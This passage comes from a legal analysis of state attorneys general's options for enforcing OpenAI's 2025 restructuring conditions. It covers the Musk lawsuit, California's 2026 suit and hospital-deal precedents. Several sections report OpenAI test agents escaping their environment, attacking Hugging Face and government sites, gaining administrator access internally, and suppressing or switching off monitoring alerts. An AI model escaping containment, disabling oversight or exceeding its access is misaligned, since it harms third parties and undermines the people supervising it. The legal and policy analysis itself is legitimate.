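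In Delaware, Jennings made the commitments a condition of her Statement of No Objection. Her office's announcement mentions no court, penalty or end date, and it doesn't show whether the full Statement contains an enforcement clause. Jennings spoke more generally of an "ongoing duty to hold OpenAI accountable". Her safest course after a breach would be an ordinary charity suit in the Court of Chancery, because her power to bring one doesn't depend on the Statement's wording.

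### Three ways to bring a case

Bonta could respond to a breach by suing to enforce the memorandum, suing under charity law, or reopening his decision not to object. Jennings could also sue under charity law, and possibly take some version of the other two steps.

| Route | What the attorney general must prove | What a court could order |
|---|---|---|
| Suing on the memorandum | A definite promise, and the Foundation's failure to keep it | Performance of the promise, or a ruling on what it means |
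| Suing under charity law | Disloyalty or serious carelessness by the Foundation's directors, or a departure from the charity's purpose | An injunction, repayment of losses, removal of directors, or a transfer of assets to another charity |
| Reopening the non-objection | False or missing information that mattered to the decision | Release from the promise not to object; with proof that the deal was also unlawful, more shares for the Foundation or a partial reversal |

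A suit on the memorandum is the easiest of these to win when the promise is precise. Bonta wouldn't need to show bad faith or public harm. If the Foundation missed the deadline for appointing a second separate director, he could prove it with a list of directors. But judges are reluctant to order people to do something vague, so a suit would help little with paragraph 12, under which OpenAI must "continue to undertake measures" to protect teenagers and others.

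A charity suit offers stronger remedies but is much harder to prove, mainly because courts defer to directors. The most drastic remedy is dissolution, which Public Citizen's *California AG Must Investigate OpenAI's Non-Profit Status* describes. Jennings would be better placed than Bonta to seek dissolution, and probably the removal of directors as well.

The memorandum makes a charity suit somewhat easier for California. In paragraph 5 the Foundation accepts that its directors owe duties to the "public beneficiaries", and paragraph 6 requires the board to make the Foundation carry out its charitable purpose. Bonta could therefore plead the same failure as both a breach of duty and a breach of contract. Directors who knowingly ignored a promise to an attorney general would also have trouble defending that as an honest business judgement.

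Reopening the non-objection would suit a case in which OpenAI had misled the attorney general before the deal closed. Suppose OpenAI had given Bonta's advisers forecasts it knew were too low, and that with accurate ones the Foundation would have received 30% of the company instead of 26%. At the roughly $500 billion value implied at closing, the four-point difference would be worth about $20 billion. Bonta could then argue that his promise not to object no longer bound him. He would still have to show that the deal broke charity law, and a court would be far more likely to order extra shares for the Foundation than to undo a recapitalization on which investors had since relied.

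If OpenAI broke a promise later, that wouldn't normally reopen Bonta's decision, because paragraph 22 concerns the information he had when he made it. He would need evidence that OpenAI never meant to keep the promise, such as an email from October 2025 planning to ignore it. He might also point to the condition about material changes to OpenAI's business. But a judge would almost certainly apply that condition only to the period before closing, because OpenAI's business changes materially every few months and the non-objection would otherwise have lapsed almost at once.

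When Bonta sued in November 2026, he used none of these routes. International Business Times UK describes two claims against the Foundation and the company, one under the state's unfair competition law and one for public nuisance. Those laws apply directly to the business, and California doesn't have to prove that any charity director was disloyal. The state wants an injunction, the profits from the alleged misconduct, and civil penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant.

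If a court counted each of the 80 reported episodes as one violation by both defendants, the penalties would total $400,000, a trivial sum for a company that investors valued at $852 billion in March. The total could be far larger if the court counted every customer OpenAI misled. The injunction matters most for safety, because OpenAI could face contempt for disobeying it. Winning one would give Bonta, through consumer law, the kind of order that the memorandum lacks.

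### If the Foundation narrowed the committee's authority

Suppose the Foundation's board decides to limit the Safety and Security Committee to reviewing public releases, ending its oversight of how the company trains and tests its models. The Foundation emails Bonta's office at 6 p.m. on Friday 4 December 2026 to say the change takes effect on Monday.

Changes to the committee fall under paragraph 11, which requires only "advance notice" and sets no number of days. Bonta could argue that notice over a weekend defeats the purpose of giving notice, and a judge might well agree. If the 21-day rule applied instead, the notice would clearly be too late. A notice that arrives after 5 p.m. counts as filed on the next business day, so the Foundation would have to wait until 28 December at the earliest. Bonta could also demand more information and hire an expert at the Foundation's expense.

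Bonta has a better argument about the change itself. Paragraph 9 says the committee "will have" the authority the nonprofit's board gave it in September 2024, which includes oversight of model development. Removing that authority looks like a breach, however much notice the Foundation gives. OpenAI would reply that a clause requiring notice of changes makes no sense unless changes are allowed. Bonta could answer that the notice rule covers changes that leave the promised powers intact, such as a new voting procedure or an additional power. Under his reading every clause has an effect, and judges usually prefer such readings.

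The memorandum sets no deadline for the attorney general's objection, but to stop a change before it happens, he would have to object before the date the Foundation has chosen for it. He would probably call OpenAI's lawyers promptly and ask them to postpone the change. They would have good reason to agree, because a public fight over the safety committee would hurt the company with investors and legislators.

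If they refused, Bonta could ask the Superior Court for a temporary restraining order, a short emergency order that a judge can grant within a day or two. He would then ask for a preliminary injunction to keep the committee's powers in place until trial. For either order, he would have to show that he was likely to win and that waiting would do more harm than the order. OpenAI would argue that a few months without the committee's oversight of testing posed no immediate danger. That would have been a reasonable argument before July 2026, but OpenAI's agents have since attacked another company during an internal test.

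The change could take effect on Monday before any judge had heard the case. Bonta could still sue to have the old powers restored and subpoena the board's papers to find out why it acted. But by then the company might have trained or tested a model without the committee's oversight, and a court can't reverse that. Jennings would probably have received notice as well, and could ask the Court of Chancery to decide whether the Foundation's directors had breached their duties.

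### Musk v. OpenAI and who else can sue

Only the attorney general and the Foundation can sue to enforce the memorandum. A former employee who learned that managers were ignoring the safety committee could report it to Bonta but couldn't enforce paragraph 9. Competitors can't enforce the memorandum either. Meta wrote to Bonta in December 2024 asking him to stop the restructuring, according to a Wall Street Journal report that CalMatters cited, but could do little more.

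People outside OpenAI therefore need a legal claim of their own, and Elon Musk had an unusually good one. He gave the charity about $38 million in its early years. In August 2024 he sued in federal court, accusing OpenAI and its leaders of abandoning the purpose he had donated for.

Neither attorney general joined Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. Musk named Bonta as a defendant alongside OpenAI and Microsoft, according to an order of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, presumably because the attorney general represents the public in disputes over charitable property. Bonta asked the judge to dismiss him from the case under the Eleventh Amendment, which bars most private suits against states in federal court, according to MLex's *California AG Bonta asks to be dismissed from Musk-OpenAI US lawsuit* (2025). In April 2025 he also refused to let Musk sue in the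 state's name. Musk's lawyers replied that the office had misread his motives and that he had no interest in buying OpenAI unless it dismantled its nonprofit structure, according to PYMNTS's *California Declines to Back Elon Musk's Lawsuit Against OpenAI*. Jennings filed a friend-of-the-court brief that disclosed her investigation.

This does not imply support for OpenAI, because both officials were investigating the same restructuring and wanted to decide for themselves what the public interest required.

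In March 2025, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers refused to halt the restructuring while Musk's lawsuit continued. She wrote that it was "a toss-up" whether his donations had created a charitable trust, as quoted in Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity*. She offered an early trial on that question because of the public interest in it, whereas the whole case might not have been ready for trial until 2027 or 2028.

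Her most useful ruling for other charities came early in 2026, when she rejected OpenAI's argument that a donor can't sue to enforce a charitable trust (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment*). The California Supreme Court had held in *Holt v. College of Osteopathic Physicians and Surgeons* (1964) that people with a "sufficient special interest" in a charitable trust may sue, and saw no reason they shouldn't supplement the attorney general's efforts. In 2005 a California appeals court let a donor who had endowed a professorship sue the UCLA Foundation after the university failed to appoint a qualified person to it. The *Restatement (Third) of Trusts*, an influential summary of trust law, also lists the person who created the trust among those who can enforce it.

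OpenAI also objected that Musk had given much of the money through donor-advised funds, accounts whose sponsors legally own the money once a donor pays it in. The judge denied OpenAI's motion in full, so the objection did not prevent a trial.

The reasoning in *Holt* could matter for the 2025 conditions because it also covers people who manage a charity. In principle, a Foundation director such as Paul Christiano could sue his fellow directors if they gave away the safety committee's powers. He would know more than any outsider and wouldn't need Bonta's permission. OpenAI might answer that Delaware law governs who can sue over a Delaware charity's internal affairs. A director who sued his colleagues would also probably not stay on the board long. Still, such a suit is one of the few private routes to court that the shared directors couldn't block by a vote.

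The trial began in Oakland in late April 2026 and lasted three weeks. Musk wanted hundreds of billions of dollars in damages, Altman's removal from the board and an end to OpenAI's for-profit status, according to the Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*. The nine jurors took less than two hours to decide that he had sued too late. The jury was advisory, but the judge adopted its finding the same day, OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reported. She dismissed the claims for breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment as "untimely", according to Fortune (2026).

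Musk had three years to sue. Since he sued in August 2024, the jurors must have thought that the three years began before August 2021. By then OpenAI had set up its for-profit unit and moved almost all of its intellectual property into it, and Musk had complained publicly that Microsoft had captured the organisation. The verdict means that donors have to sue soon after a charity begins to drift from its mission, when the evidence is weakest and the charity can still say that nothing important has changed.

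According to the Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026), the jury stopped at the first question on the verdict form and never decided whether a trust existed or whether OpenAI had betrayed its purpose. The verdict therefore doesn't show that OpenAI kept to its charitable purpose or that Musk's theory was wrong. It also doesn't settle how long an attorney general would have to sue, even though Musk lost because of a deadline.

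The jurors also didn't reach OpenAI's argument that Musk had "unclean hands" because he had tried to hire its employees for a rival business, according to Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring*. Any private enforcer with enough money to fight OpenAI for two years will probably have its own interests, which may not match those of the charity's beneficiaries. Bonta had raised a similar worry when he refused to let Musk act for the state.

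The case did make public Kolter's account of the safety committee's delays, evidence about Altman's investments, and the private notes of OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. In the notes, Brockman wrote in 2017 that it would be "wrong to steal the non-profit" from Musk and convert it without him. Bonta and Jennings could have demanded such papers during their reviews, and may have done so, but the public saw them because a private plaintiff sued.

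Musk's lead lawyer in 2025, Marc Toberoff, said the attorneys general "cannot sanitize OpenAI's unlawful conduct" by making a deal, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk Lawyer Vows Legal Fight to Unwind OpenAI Restructuring* (2025). He was right in the narrow legal sense that their agreements didn't stop Musk's case from going to trial six months later. Musk has said he will appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, and his antitrust claims about OpenAI's fundraising were still unresolved in May 2026 (SFist, 2026). To revive the charity claims, he would first have to overturn the finding that he sued too late.

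## What California and Delaware did after the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing internally escaped their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. Several hundred agents took part over about two and a half days. OpenAI made the incident public on 21 July. Within four months, California had investigated and sued, and Delaware had opened its own inquiry.

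The agents ran on experimental models that OpenAI had not released, so the harm came at the stage the 2025 conditions cover least clearly.

### California's investigation and subpoena

Bonta announced a formal investigation in the first days of September. He said his office had been "engaged with this incident since the start", according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), a newsletter item based on Politico's reporting. He also said he was watching whether the AI industry obeyed state laws on consumer protection, antitrust, data security, privacy and civil rights. He didn't list charity law, but that means little by itself, because he was talking about the whole industry and most AI companies aren't controlled by a charity.

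Bonta almost certainly served the subpoena on OpenAI on Wednesday 30 September, although news reports disagree slightly about the date. According to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026), he had served it "yesterday" and had announced the investigation "last month". He announced the investigation in September, so the release must date from October. Singh's Reuters report, *California AG Bonta issues subpoena to OpenAI over AI cybersecurity risks*, dates the announcement of the subpoena to Thursday 1 October.

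The subpoena covered the Hugging Face attack and other cybersecurity incidents and risks involving OpenAI's models. A week earlier, the company had disclosed that its agents had interacted in unexpected ways with the websites of the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Census Bureau, according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*. OpenAI told CBS that it looked forward to giving Bonta's office information about the incident.

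Bonta said that developers must make sure their models don't carry out cyberattacks, "either during model testing and development" or after release. His statement covers the testing stage more clearly than anything in the October 2025 memorandum. His office ended the press release with a long account of his work on AI, including two legal advisories, a letter to 12 companies about children and his opposition to federal limits on state regulation. The account left out the agreement with OpenAI, the only document in which the company had made safety promises to him.

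### Delaware's subpoena

Delaware followed about a month later. On 2 November, Baker reported that Jennings's department had served an investigative subpoena on OpenAI, a year after she decided not to oppose the restructuring.

Jennings could have issued the subpoena under any of several powers. Delaware law lets the attorney general subpoena witnesses and evidence in matters of public peace, safety and justice, which easily covers a cyberattack. She also enforces the state's consumer fraud law and supervises its charities. It is unclear which power the subpoena rests on and whether it cites the 2025 commitments. The Alabama Attorney General's Office (2026), by contrast, named the section of its state code in its own subpoena to OpenAI.

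The choice would affect what Jennings can usefully ask. A public safety or consumer inquiry would focus on what the agents did and what OpenAI had told people about its testing. If she were supervising a charity, she would also ask what the Foundation's directors had heard about earlier escapes, whether the Safety and Security Committee had asked for tighter controls, and whether managers had complied.

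Delaware is the more natural place to test the 2025 conditions because Jennings would not first have to argue about which state's law applied. But in mid-November, Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* described Bonta's lawsuit as the first by any state over the cyberattacks, so Jennings had not sued by then.

### California's lawsuit of 16 November

Bonta sued on 16 November, 47 days after serving the subpoena. He filed in the Superior Court in San Francisco, which also hears disputes under the memorandum. He named the Foundation and the company as defendants and reserved the option to add up to 100 others.

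The California Attorney General calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". The state says OpenAI knew its models were dangerous and tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight. It says that in the weeks before the attack, OpenAI "ignored or missed signs" that agents had already escaped and were misusing other people's computing resources. The state also alleges that agents attacked software databases, public information websites and foreign government databases holding sensitive health information, and gained administrator access to critical systems inside OpenAI.

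According to International Business Times UK, Bonta alleges that OpenAI's models accessed non-public data on Australian government websites in June 2026, a month before the attack on Hugging Face. Of these incidents, this one matters most for the claim of foreseeability. If OpenAI knew about it at the time, it continued testing despite a warning. If it found out only when it later reviewed its records, the episode is better evidence of poor monitoring than of recklessness.

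Bonta also used OpenAI's own research against it. An Associated Press report carried by Scripps News, *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit*, describes two examples. In October, OpenAI reported that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and switch monitoring off. A month later, it published research finding that models become harder to supervise as they become more capable.

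The most widely quoted allegation is that OpenAI admitted to more than 80 losses of control. NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reported that this was more than OpenAI had disclosed publicly or outside researchers had found. A Vietnamese newspaper report, An ninh Thủ đô's *California kiện OpenAI vì cáo buộc vi phạm an ninh mạng*, puts the number OpenAI had disclosed at 27. If that is right, OpenAI had publicly disclosed about a third of the episodes.

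The 80 incidents Bonta cited are episodes OpenAI itself reported, not all confirmed cyberattacks, according to International Business Times UK. His statement called the Hugging Face attack "only one of 80 known incidents", which makes the others sound similar. An agent that visits a website it wasn't supposed to and an agent that steals credentials could both count as a loss of control. Until OpenAI or a court publishes the list, outsiders can't tell how many of the incidents were serious.

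Bonta blames OpenAI for that gap. According to the complaint, OpenAI answered his subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of "a few dozen" messages to outsiders that described selected incidents in general terms. NPR reports that the state also accuses the company of discouraging employees from speaking up about safety. The complaint refers to "subpoenas," so the office must have served at least one more than it announced.

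A lawsuit helps with this problem even if the claims fail. Once a case is under way, each side can demand documents from the other and question witnesses under oath, and a judge can punish a party that withholds evidence. Bonta could have asked a court only to enforce his subpoenas, but by suing he can seek both the same documents and a remedy.

### The unfair competition claim

Bonta's first claim uses California's Unfair Competition Law, section 17200 of the Business and Professions Code, which prohibits "unlawful, unfair or fraudulent" business practices. Any one of the three is enough for a claim, and the practice doesn't have to harm a competitor.

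To prove that OpenAI's conduct was "fraudulent," the state only has to show that the company's statements were likely to deceive the public, not that OpenAI meant to deceive anyone or that a particular customer lost money. Bonta alleges that OpenAI assured people it tested experimental models in secure, constantly monitored environments, and that it failed to follow its own policies. Some of the evidence comes from OpenAI, which, according to NPR, admitted after the attack that it had not monitored its agents in ways its own researchers considered important.

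OpenAI could reply that general remarks about taking safety seriously are opinions or aspirations, and that falling short of them doesn't make them false. That reply would work for vague promises, but it would be much weaker if OpenAI had made a specific claim about how it monitored a test and the monitoring didn't happen.

The word "unlawful" lets the state base its claim on a violation of another law. Bonta also alleges that OpenAI's agents entered other people's systems without permission, and hacking is a crime. But California's computer crime law is mostly aimed at people who knowingly access a system without permission, and a court might ask whether anyone at OpenAI did. Nobody seems to have told the agents to attack Hugging Face. A deception claim avoids this problem because people at OpenAI made the public statements.

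Under this law, only public officials can collect civil penalties, which are capped at $2,500 per violation. A judge setting the amount considers how serious and persistent the misconduct was, whether it was wilful, and how much money the defendant has. The judge also decides what counts as one violation. For illustration, if a court found that OpenAI had misled one million Californian customers and counted each customer as one violation, the maximum would be $2.5 billion for each defendant.

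Disgorgement, an order to give up profits gained through misconduct, would be hard to calculate because OpenAI was testing models it wasn't yet selling. The state could argue that customers paid for ChatGPT partly because they trusted OpenAI's assurances, or that OpenAI saved money by building a cheaper test environment. Either theory would need an economist and leave much to dispute.

### The public nuisance claim

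A public nuisance is something that interferes with the rights or comfort of a whole community or a large number of people. The classic examples are local, such as a factory that poisons the air. Section 3494 of California's Civil Code lets a public officer go to court to end a public nuisance, and a court order to do so is called an abatement order.

To win, the state generally has to show that the interference is substantial and unreasonable. Judges weigh the harm against the value of the activity that causes it. According to International Business Times UK, California argues that possible harm to businesses, public institutions and internet users outweighs the social value of unsafe testing. Reuters reported that the state also accuses OpenAI of disrupting local organisations and services, and so interfering with Californians' use of their property.

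Bonta's office argued in the summary of its announcement, the California Department of Justice's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), that the public should not have to pay to protect itself from OpenAI's experiments. If OpenAI spends less on containing its agents, every hospital and bank with an internet connection may have to spend more on defending itself. Nuisance law exists to shift this kind of cost back to whoever caused it.

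California courts have applied nuisance law to much more than smoke and noise. In 2017 an appeals court upheld a judgment against former makers of lead paint because they had promoted it for use inside homes while knowing it was dangerous. The makers' knowledge was very important in that case, which is probably why Bonta's lawyers allege so insistently that OpenAI knew its models were dangerous. OpenAI has published warnings about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade, and the state treats them as evidence that the company could foresee one.

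The claim has weaknesses that the lead paint case didn't have. Lead paint was still on the walls of many thousands of homes when the court ordered a clean-up, whereas the attack on Hugging Face is over. The state therefore has to argue that the nuisance is the way OpenAI continues to test its models. Much of the harm the state describes also lies in the future. NPR reported that the lawsuit cites possible attacks on power grids, emergency infrastructure, hospital systems and financial institutions. A judge may well accept that a serious and continuing risk can be a nuisance, but the state will have a stronger case if it can show that people in California have already suffered disruption.

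OpenAI might also argue that its agents acted on their own, against its wishes. Bonta anticipated this at his press conference, where he compared AI to a car or a toy and said that the law was simple: "don't build or test things that can hurt people without proper safeguards". He seems right on this point, because calling software "rogue" mainly means that its makers were surprised by what it did, and software isn't a person who can be blamed.

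Both claims could lead to an injunction. Reuters reported that Bonta wants an order making OpenAI develop and test its models safely. A judge couldn't enforce an order worded that way, because a court can hold OpenAI in contempt only if the order is clear enough to obey. The state's lawyers would have to replace "safely" with specific duties, such as keeping test systems off the internet, having a person watch certain experiments, or reporting an escape within a fixed number of days. Writing those duties takes technical expertise that Bonta's office was still building at the start of the year.

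### OpenAI's reply

OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri told NPR that California seemed to be singling out one company for a problem all the leading AI developers had found. He told the Associated Press by email that OpenAI had published detailed technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards, and created a framework for identifying agents that depart from its instructions.

He has a point about the industry, since Anthropic and Meta have both said that their own AI systems hacked into places they shouldn't have, according to NPR. But Bonta seems to have looked beyond OpenAI. In September he said his office was also examining Anthropic, according to TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures*.

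The complaint about unequal treatment is close to useless as a legal defence. A speeding driver doesn't escape a fine because others were speeding, and prosecutors have wide freedom to choose whom to sue first. Industry practice is more relevant to the nuisance claim, where a court asks whether OpenAI behaved unreasonably. If every leading developer had trouble containing agents, perhaps the problem was hard and OpenAI wasn't careless. The state can answer that a whole industry can be careless at once, and that a company that can't contain a model can choose not to run it.

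Bonta also had some reason to avoid a lawsuit. The Los Angeles Times cites an August report that AI-related venture capital in California reached $366 billion in 2026, half of it linked to Anthropic and OpenAI, and that the money helped turn a state budget deficit into a surplus. This makes the lawsuit harder to explain as an easy way to get attention, though it doesn't show that the lawsuit is fair.

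A better objection is that the lawsuit could discourage candour. Bonta has used OpenAI's warnings, its published research and its description of the attack as a "warning shot" to argue that it knew the danger, so other companies might decide it is safer to study these problems less or publish less about them. In September OpenAI had committed to a disclosure framework under which it would report incidents "even when significance is uncertain", according to Reuters. The lawsuit makes that promise riskier to keep. But the state is also suing over what OpenAI concealed, and the gap between 27 and 80 suggests that voluntary disclosure missed a lot.

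International Business Times UK noted just after the filing that no court had ruled on either claim. California gives a defendant 30 days after service to respond to a complaint, so OpenAI's response wasn't due before 16 December. On the Sunday after he sued, Bonta wrote in his newsletter that the company had "disregarded red flags", according to Reuters' *California AG Bonta filed lawsuit against OpenAI over model security, public safety*.

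### Why Bonta didn't sue on the 2025 conditions

Bonta cites the unfair competition law and the nuisance statute on the front page of the complaint, but no charity law. He doesn't mention the memorandum or the Safety and Security Committee in the opening paragraphs, where he sets out his allegations against OpenAI. Yet several of those allegations concern subjects close to those the memorandum covers.

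| What Bonta alleges | Closest condition in the memorandum | Whether the allegation would prove a breach |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards | The safety committee has authority to require mitigation measures (paragraphs 9 and 11) | Only if the company withheld a decision from the committee or overrode it |
| OpenAI put growth and speed ahead of safety | The company's certificate must contain the mission-only rule (paragraph 8) | Probably not, because the certificate does contain the rule |
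| OpenAI lost control of agents more than 80 times | OpenAI will keep taking measures to reduce risks "to teens and others" (paragraph 12) | Only if it had more or less stopped taking them |
| OpenAI gave investigators very little information | Senior staff attend quarterly meetings and supply "timely information" (paragraph 18) | Possibly, if it was equally unhelpful in the meetings |
| OpenAI misled the public about its testing | The company publishes a yearly report on its progress toward the mission (paragraph 17) | No |

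Bonta mainly accuses OpenAI of putting growth ahead of safety. The mission-only rule in the second row exists to stop exactly that, and the company's directors would have broken it if they had knowingly accepted a weak test environment to launch a product sooner. But paragraph 8 only requires the company to have the rule in its certificate. A director who ignores the rule breaches a duty owed within the company, and the Foundation is best placed to object. Bonta would have to argue that the Foundation's directors neglected their own duties by letting it happen. The failing he describes in OpenAI's "internal culture" could also exist without any board decision.

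The conditions were therefore weak where Bonta needed them. They let a committee demand safer tests, but if the committee doesn't object, OpenAI can test models dangerously without violating any of the conditions.

The difficulty of proof is another part of the explanation, and I would guess it was a larger part in November 2026, when the state still lacked most of OpenAI's internal documents.

 

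To show that OpenAI misled the public, his lawyers could compare what it had published with what its agents had done, and OpenAI had supplied much of the evidence for both. To show a breach of the memorandum, they would need the safety committee's minutes, its requests to managers and the managers' replies, which wouldn't be in the blog posts and redacted messages OpenAI handed over. Under consumer law, the state also wouldn't have to argue about whether the Foundation's directors deserve the usual deference.

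The penalties are weaker evidence for the same conclusion. The memorandum has no penalties. But if Bonta had mainly wanted a large fine, he might have led with California's AI safety law, which allows up to $1 million per violation. That law doesn't appear on the front page of the complaint either.

The way the office divides its work probably mattered too, since consumer lawyers tend to bring consumer cases. Nicklas Akers, who is listed first among the state's eight lawyers on the complaint, has led the office's consumer protection section for years. Christopher Lamerdin, who signed the office's first letter to OpenAI about the restructuring, isn't among the eight. Bonta had also thought about harm from ChatGPT as a consumer issue before he signed the memorandum. In The San Francisco Standard's *California puts OpenAI on notice about ‘serious concerns’ with ChatGPT’s safety* (2025), he said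 that antitrust, consumer protection and criminal laws all applied to AI. He also said he would let OpenAI decide how to make its product safer, because "we're interested in the outcome". But the memorandum he signed seven weeks later mostly regulates how OpenAI handles safety, including who sits on which committee and who must inform whom.

Bonta may also have avoided a lawsuit over the memorandum because it would have raised questions about what his office had learned in its quarterly meetings and whether he had settled for too little in 2025. Nothing in the record shows that this influenced him, and the other reasons are enough to explain his decision.

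If Bonta left out charity claims because he lacked proof, he may add them once he has OpenAI's internal documents. He could ask to amend his complaint, or argue under his existing claim that a breach of charity law is an "unlawful" business practice. If he left them out because the conditions are too weak, the documents won't help him.

The safety committee's conduct may become an issue in the case anyway, because Bonta sued the Foundation as well as the company. California courts generally hold a defendant liable for unfair competition only if it took part in the practice or controlled the people who did. The Foundation didn't run the tests, so to hold it responsible, the state would probably have to show how its board and committee supervised them.

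The Foundation's easiest defence is that testing was the company's business and the Foundation had no real part in it. But in October 2025 it told the California and Delaware attorneys general that it would oversee safety across OpenAI, through a committee with authority over model development. The defence would therefore help the Foundation against the consumer claim, but it would also help anyone who wants to argue that the Foundation has neglected its charitable duties.

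Bonta is also in an awkward position, because his office protects the Foundation's assets for the public and he is asking a court to fine the Foundation. Any money the company pays would also reduce the value of the Foundation's shares. If the Foundation's stake is now about 22%, it would bear roughly $220 million of every $1 billion the company paid. An injunction would avoid most of that cost, since OpenAI would have to spend money on safer testing instead of paying it to the state.

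## How similar conditions have fared in hospital and health insurer deals

No court has yet had to enforce the 2025 conditions on OpenAI, so the best evidence of how they might fare comes from health care. Since the 1990s, state officials have let companies take over nonprofit hospitals and insurers in return for promises about what would happen next. Some of those promises are old enough that companies have broken them, gone bankrupt or argued in court about what the promises meant.

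In these deals, as in OpenAI's, a charity gives up a valuable business to a company with investors, and the attorney general worries about both the price and the service the public will get. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *Surviving the AG Conversion Process* (2014) told California hospitals to expect conditions lasting five to 10 years. Typical conditions were to keep the emergency department open, provide a minimum amount of charity care and report on compliance every year. California and Rhode Island can refuse to approve a hospital deal, which gives their attorneys general a stronger bargaining position than Bonta and Jennings had with OpenAI.

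It is harder to say how often buyers keep such promises. *Not-for-Profit Hospitals* (1997), a report by the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, examined how the sellers in 14 transactions valued their assets, found buyers and negotiated terms, and where the money went. The sales produced about $950 million in net proceeds, and in 12 of the 14 the money went to charitable foundations. Most of the agreements included promises of continued charity care, but the boards of the new for-profit hospitals or joint ventures were responsible for monitoring compliance. GAO did not check whether the hospitals kept these promises, and no later study seems to measure compliance across many deals.

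The best-documented cases probably make conditions look weaker than they are, because disputes attract more lawsuits and press coverage than compliance does. In 2018, for example, three California hospitals asked Attorney General Xavier Becerra to reduce the charity care they owed under earlier conditions, and he refused, according to Nonprofit Quarterly (2018). The hospitals evidently considered the conditions binding, since they asked for permission to provide less.

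### Blue Cross of California and its two foundations

In 1993 the nonprofit insurer Blue Cross of California moved into for-profit business through a company called WellPoint. State regulators approved the change without requiring the insurer to give anything to charity, according to Consumer Reports (2013). A year later the California Department of Corporations, which handled the case instead of the attorney general, decided that the deal had failed to protect the charity's assets.

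The department asked Blue Cross to put at least 40% of its WellPoint stock into a new foundation. Blue Cross offered 22.5%, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Blue Cross Offers Part of WellPoint* (1994). It eventually agreed to give up everything, more than $3.2 billion in cash and stock, which funded the creation of the California Endowment and the California HealthCare Foundation.

The state got much more than it first demanded, partly because WellPoint was planning a $1.89 billion merger with another managed care company. The head of the department could have blocked the merger, although the Los Angeles Times (1995) reported that few people expected him to. Bonta and Jennings have no such approval to withhold from OpenAI.

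The 1995 settlement also limited the old insurer's influence over the new charities. Up to nine of the main foundation's 20 directors could come from Blue Cross, as could up to three of the six directors of the nonprofit that held the stock. The department could reject six nominees. The overlap at OpenAI is greater, and the October 2025 terms give neither attorney general the right to reject a nominee.

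The settlement was durable because it depended very little on anyone's future behaviour. Once the foundations had the assets, no official needed to check every year that the insurer was keeping its promises. But the settlement protected the charity's wealth without restricting how the insurer operated. The nonprofit that received the stock had to sell it gradually, so it would eventually lose any say over how WellPoint treated patients. A similar settlement with OpenAI would have produced a very rich charity that could not stop a model's release.

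### A ten-year promise at Mission Hospital

In 2019 HCA Healthcare, the largest hospital company in the United States, bought the nonprofit Mission Health for $1.5 billion. *Lessons Learned from HCA’s Purchase of Mission Hospital* (2025) describes Mission as the dominant hospital system in western North Carolina, centred on an 815-bed hospital in Asheville. The proceeds went to a new charity, Dogwood Health Trust.

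The legal process was similar to OpenAI's. North Carolina law required Mission to notify the attorney general, Josh Stein, 30 days before the sale, and he could take another 30 days to review it. In January 2019, after HCA had accepted several changes, he wrote in a letter that he did not object.

HCA promised not to "discontinue the provision of" certain services at Mission Hospital for ten years, including emergency, trauma and cancer care. The agreement does not define "discontinue". The North Carolina Department of Justice's *HCA fact sheet* (2023) says Attorney General Josh Stein negotiated these protections. But according to the North Carolina Business Court's *Order and Opinion on Cross-Motions for Summary Judgment and Motion to Exclude* (2026), HCA and Mission wrote the clause and its list of services, and Stein's review did not change them.

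Dogwood hired an independent monitor, and HCA's lawyers wrote in 2023 that the monitor had confirmed compliance every year since the sale, according to Healthcare Dive. Stein still sued that December, alleging that HCA had understaffed the emergency department and no longer had the cancer specialists to start patients on chemotherapy or treat adults with complex blood cancers. Federal inspectors have issued the hospital an "immediate jeopardy" finding, their most serious, four times in five years, according to the North Carolina Department of Justice's *AG Jackson Wins Key Arguments as HCA/Mission Hospital Case Proceeds to Trial* (2026).

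The monitor and the inspectors could both have been right, because a monitor checks a company against its contract. HCA says its contract forbids it only from eliminating a service completely. The state says HCA must provide the listed services at or above their level before the sale, and that a service can be so poor that HCA has in effect discontinued it.

Emails from the negotiations help both sides. Mission's chief executive told HCA that his board expected the hospital "as we know it" to continue for at least ten years, but he accepted a literal list of services after HCA resisted broader wording. In July 2026 Judge Julianna Earp ruled that both readings were reasonable and that a trial would have to decide between them. The state won an argument over the word "provision". HCA had claimed that it only had to supply the building, staff and equipment for doctors who chose to use them,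 but the judge held that it had to make the services themselves available.

HCA's best evidence came from the state's own files. During the 2018 review, a lawyer in Stein's office told colleagues that Mission's board believed HCA would maintain current services at current levels, but "[t]hat's not what the APA says" (the APA is the purchase agreement). HCA argued that the attorney general therefore could not now claim the opposite. Earp declined to decide the case on that basis, partly because it was unclear whether the attorney general had agreed with his lawyer or whether HCA had ever heard her view. Earp left the argument open for trial.

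Bonta's staff could face a similar problem if they learned of weak safety testing in a quarterly meeting and did not object, because OpenAI might later argue that they had accepted it. The memorandum's statement that Bonta waived none of his rights would help him, but objecting in writing at the time would be safer.

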